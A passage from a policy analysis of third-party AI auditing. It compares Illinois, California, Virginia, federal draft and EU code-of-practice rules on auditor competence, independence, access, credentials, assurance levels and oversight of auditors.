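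Enforcement relies on complaints. The agency may investigate when it receives one, and the law protects an auditor's employees who make one. However, the law does not provide for routine inspections. A covered audit report goes to the auditee, and this law does not require the auditee to publish it, so few outsiders will see enough to complain. In New York, a complaint-based system missed most of the problems the Comptroller's staff later found.

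### Whether standards or auditors should come first

Business groups opposed the registry because AI auditing was not yet an established profession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wrote that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. On that view, a registry would list auditors before anyone had agreed what an audit should contain.

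The description of the field as lacking standards is largely fair. Few auditors in the 2022 survey used a standardised framework, and Bramwell makes a similar complaint about Illinois. But the lack of standards is a weaker argument against a registry where each auditor is asked to publish its procedures, because a standard-setter would want to compare those procedures. The Business Software Alliance raised similar objections in 2025 and preferred impact assessments, which companies usually carry out themselves. Its members would benefit if the lack of standards postponed outside audits indefinitely.

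This postponement has happened in California. The committee lists several AI bills that originally required hiring independent auditors but later dropped the requirement, including the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. As of July 2026, no bill with such a requirement had become law there. The committee attributed this to the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. But auditors have little reason to build a practice or agree on methods until someone has to hire them. Oakland Privacy, which supported the registry, expected new demand to draw people into the work and thought the state should encourage this.

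Under the version of SB 813 that the committee examined, a seven-member commission would have set a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for best practice. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law omits the commission and both standards, and instead requires the agency to look at existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the systems well, but they will help choose the criteria for their own employers' auditors.

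What the bill offered companies changed even more. In 2025, it would have let a developer defend itself against a claim for injury or damage by showing that an approved private body had certified its product. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. If the diabetic mother in the supplement example sued over the capsule answer, a court could consider a favourable audit and still find the developer careless. This is a great improvement, because companies with the worst products would benefit most from a certificate that protected them from lawsuits, and so would look hardest for a lenient certifier.

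The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders only a study of whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026. Under the act, the commission is to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates the bill, HB 797, by describing it as an order to recommend legislation for licensing auditors.

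A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go furthest. According to the California committee's summary, a federal centre would license verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, receive their results, and suspend or revoke licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed organisation twice a year and give it timely access to staff and unredacted documents. Developers would apparently still choose which one to hire. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft for discussion in June 2026, so its terms could change a good deal.

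### External evaluators in the EU's code of practice

Developers may sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

The code defines a qualified evaluator more directly than Illinois does. Evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and the ability to keep information secure. A team that is good at testing for cyberattacks would not automatically qualify to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, which suits a field whose members usually specialise. Independent evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management, and must reach their conclusions free of its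 control. California's criteria for verification organisations use similar language.

Signatories can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the process. They can also do without them if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic about the shortage of evaluators, but a developer offering poor terms might benefit when nobody applies, unless the EU's AI Office examines the terms.

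These outsiders evaluate models and do not audit the developer's compliance with the code. Their work resembles the tests METR and Apollo Research have run, while an Illinois auditor would check whether the company followed its framework. A developer active in both places may need both an evaluator and an auditor.

| | Illinois | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to hire an outsider | Every year from 2028 | None under these two laws | For signatories, with two exceptions |
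| Competence | Experience of employing or contracting frontier safety experts | A team that collectively has the necessary skills | Expertise in the particular risk and experience of evaluating models |
| Independence | No financial interest on either side | No tie likely to impair judgement, and no review of one's own work | No financial, operational or management dependence |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access, but the report must list gaps in it | Adequate access, information and time |
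| Publication | A summary and a redacted report | A report to the auditee | Evaluators' reports to the AI Office, and a public summary where needed |
| Sanctions on the developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None for declining an audit | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Sanctions on the auditor | None in the act | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | None in the code |

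Under the AI Act, the Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, roughly a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. But it would have to show a breach of the Act itself, since following the code is only one way to comply.

### What professional credentials test

California asks auditors to list their certifications, and the Illinois requirement of "demonstrated competence" will lead firms to obtain some. The available credentials and standards cover quite different things.

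ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for organisations that certify other companies' AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which a company controls its use of AI. It sets out what a certifier's staff must know and how the certifier must protect its impartiality, and it builds on general rules that forbid certifiers from consulting for the companies they certify. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against the standard, partly by watching its auditors at work, which is an advantage over a written test. But the audits still assess the management system, so the online shop could have a sound procedure for reviewing health complaints and earn its certificate while its assistant went on recommending the capsule.

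ISACA, a professional association for information technology auditors, offers individuals a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification and pass a multiple-choice examination on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. This kind of examination can test whether somebody knows what a training set is and which records to ask for, but not whether they would notice a misleading medical claim in the fourth reply of a long conversation.

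The AICPA uses attestation, in which an accountant examines a company's statement against stated criteria and gives an opinion on it. AIUC, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, has written one set of criteria, called AIUC-1. It covers subjects such as security, safety and reliability, and includes both a review of controls and repeated technical tests. Attestation against criteria like these combines the accountants' discipline with tests of what a product does. AIUC has an insurer's interest in finding expensive faults, but it also has certificates and policies to sell.

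AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluator's independence, access and openness in reporting. It is the only one of these routes designed for outside evaluations of AI models, and if a developer refused its conditions, the refusal would at least be visible. But it covers only the terms of the work, so evaluators have to show their skill in other ways. The evaluators who wrote it are also the ones it applies to, so they know the obstacles best but have an interest in setting conditions they can meet.

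No study seems to compare audits by people or firms that hold any of these credentials with audits by those that don't. None of the routes requires a candidate to find a planted fault in a model, as a proficiency test would. The closest evidence on credentials in general is discouraging. Gujarat's pollution auditors also needed regular recertification, yet they often filed false reports until the terms of the job changed.

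A direct study would be possible but large. Suppose that auditors without a credential find a planted fault 60% of the time and auditors with one find it 75% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 150 attempts in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150

Having each person make several attempts on different models would help in a field of a few hundred people, although one person's attempts are not fully independent. The researchers would also have to separate the effect of the training from differences in ability, since more capable people may be more likely to seek a credential.

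Standards can also become outdated quickly. Krywko reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An examination written before tools could translate a model's internal activity into text would not cover those tools or the made-up details they sometimes produce. California requires its agency to review the criteria for verification organisations regularly, but sets no interval.

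### Levels of assurance

Readers need to know how much confidence a particular audit deserves as well as what credentials the auditor holds, since even a skilled team can't establish much in three days with access only to a chat window. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this confidence. The levels differ in how long and how deeply auditors investigate, and in how much they must rely on the company's own statements.

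The first level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the auditors rely heavily on information the company supplies. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, examine the organisation as well as its models, and check more of the company's claims. The third and fourth levels move towards continuous verification, and the fourth is meant to work even if the company actively tries to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The upper levels still need research because nobody yet knows how to rule out, for example, a training run that a company is determined to hide.

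The scale would make the phrase "independently audited" more informative. Two developers could both satisfy Illinois's requirement, one with a short document review and the other with months of testing and interviews, and their published summaries might look much alike. Readers could distinguish the two audits if each summary stated its level, though they still wouldn't know how well the auditors had done their work. Someone would also have to prevent auditors from claiming a higher level than they had earned.

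Auditors can reach a high level of assurance while examining only a narrow question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An effective assessment must avoid all three failures, which concern what auditors examine and for whose benefit, whereas assurance levels concern how certain the auditors are.

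The new laws meet those conditions unevenly. The Illinois audit covers catastrophic risks but leaves out bad health advice, discrimination and most of the other harms people already face. California's registry is broader because it applies to audits under any state law, but it doesn't require any audits. California improved its bill by dropping the legal shield that would have protected companies. The first condition is the hardest to judge from a statute. An Illinois auditor can confirm that a developer tested its models as its framework required, but the danger may still come from something the framework doesn't cover.

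There are still good reasons for narrow audits. A team with expertise in biological weapons should not spend its time on supplement advice, and a law that covered every harm would need many more auditors than exist. Audits for catastrophic risk and audits for other harms could have different auditors and standards. But it would be a mistake to let a company advertise that it passed a catastrophic risk audit as proof that its products are safe in general.

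### Who would oversee the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also argue for a body to oversee auditors, partly to keep audits from becoming box-ticking as more firms enter the market. The alternative is to rely on auditors to protect their own reputations. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after fraud came to light at the energy company Enron, whose accounts it had approved. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the new laws, cites this as proof that one case can destroy an auditor.

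Arthur Andersen's failure supports oversight at least as well, because the firm had one of the best reputations in its profession and fear of losing it did not prevent the failure. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects samples of their finished work and can discipline them. California's registry will register AI auditors and have some power to discipline them. Neither state has arranged for routine inspection of finished AI audits, which would be the closest equivalent to the back-checks that helped make Gujarat's auditors honest.

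The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund AI evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they have picked. Like other proposals for payment reform, a clearinghouse could end auditors' dependence on individual developers, but it would also have great power over a small profession. An evaluator that criticised the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation and its income, so it would be safer for one body to pay auditors and another to judge their work.

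An overseer of frontier AI audits could recheck every audit if, for example, six developers each had one a year. Gujarat's regulator had hundreds of plants to deal with and could recheck only a fifth of the readings. With six audits, sampling a fifth would mean rechecking about one a year, and a careless auditor might go years without a check. To recheck an audit, the overseer could have a second team reread the unredacted evidence, rerun some of the tests and interview some of the same engineers. It would need a right of access that Illinois has not clearly given even to its own Attorney General.
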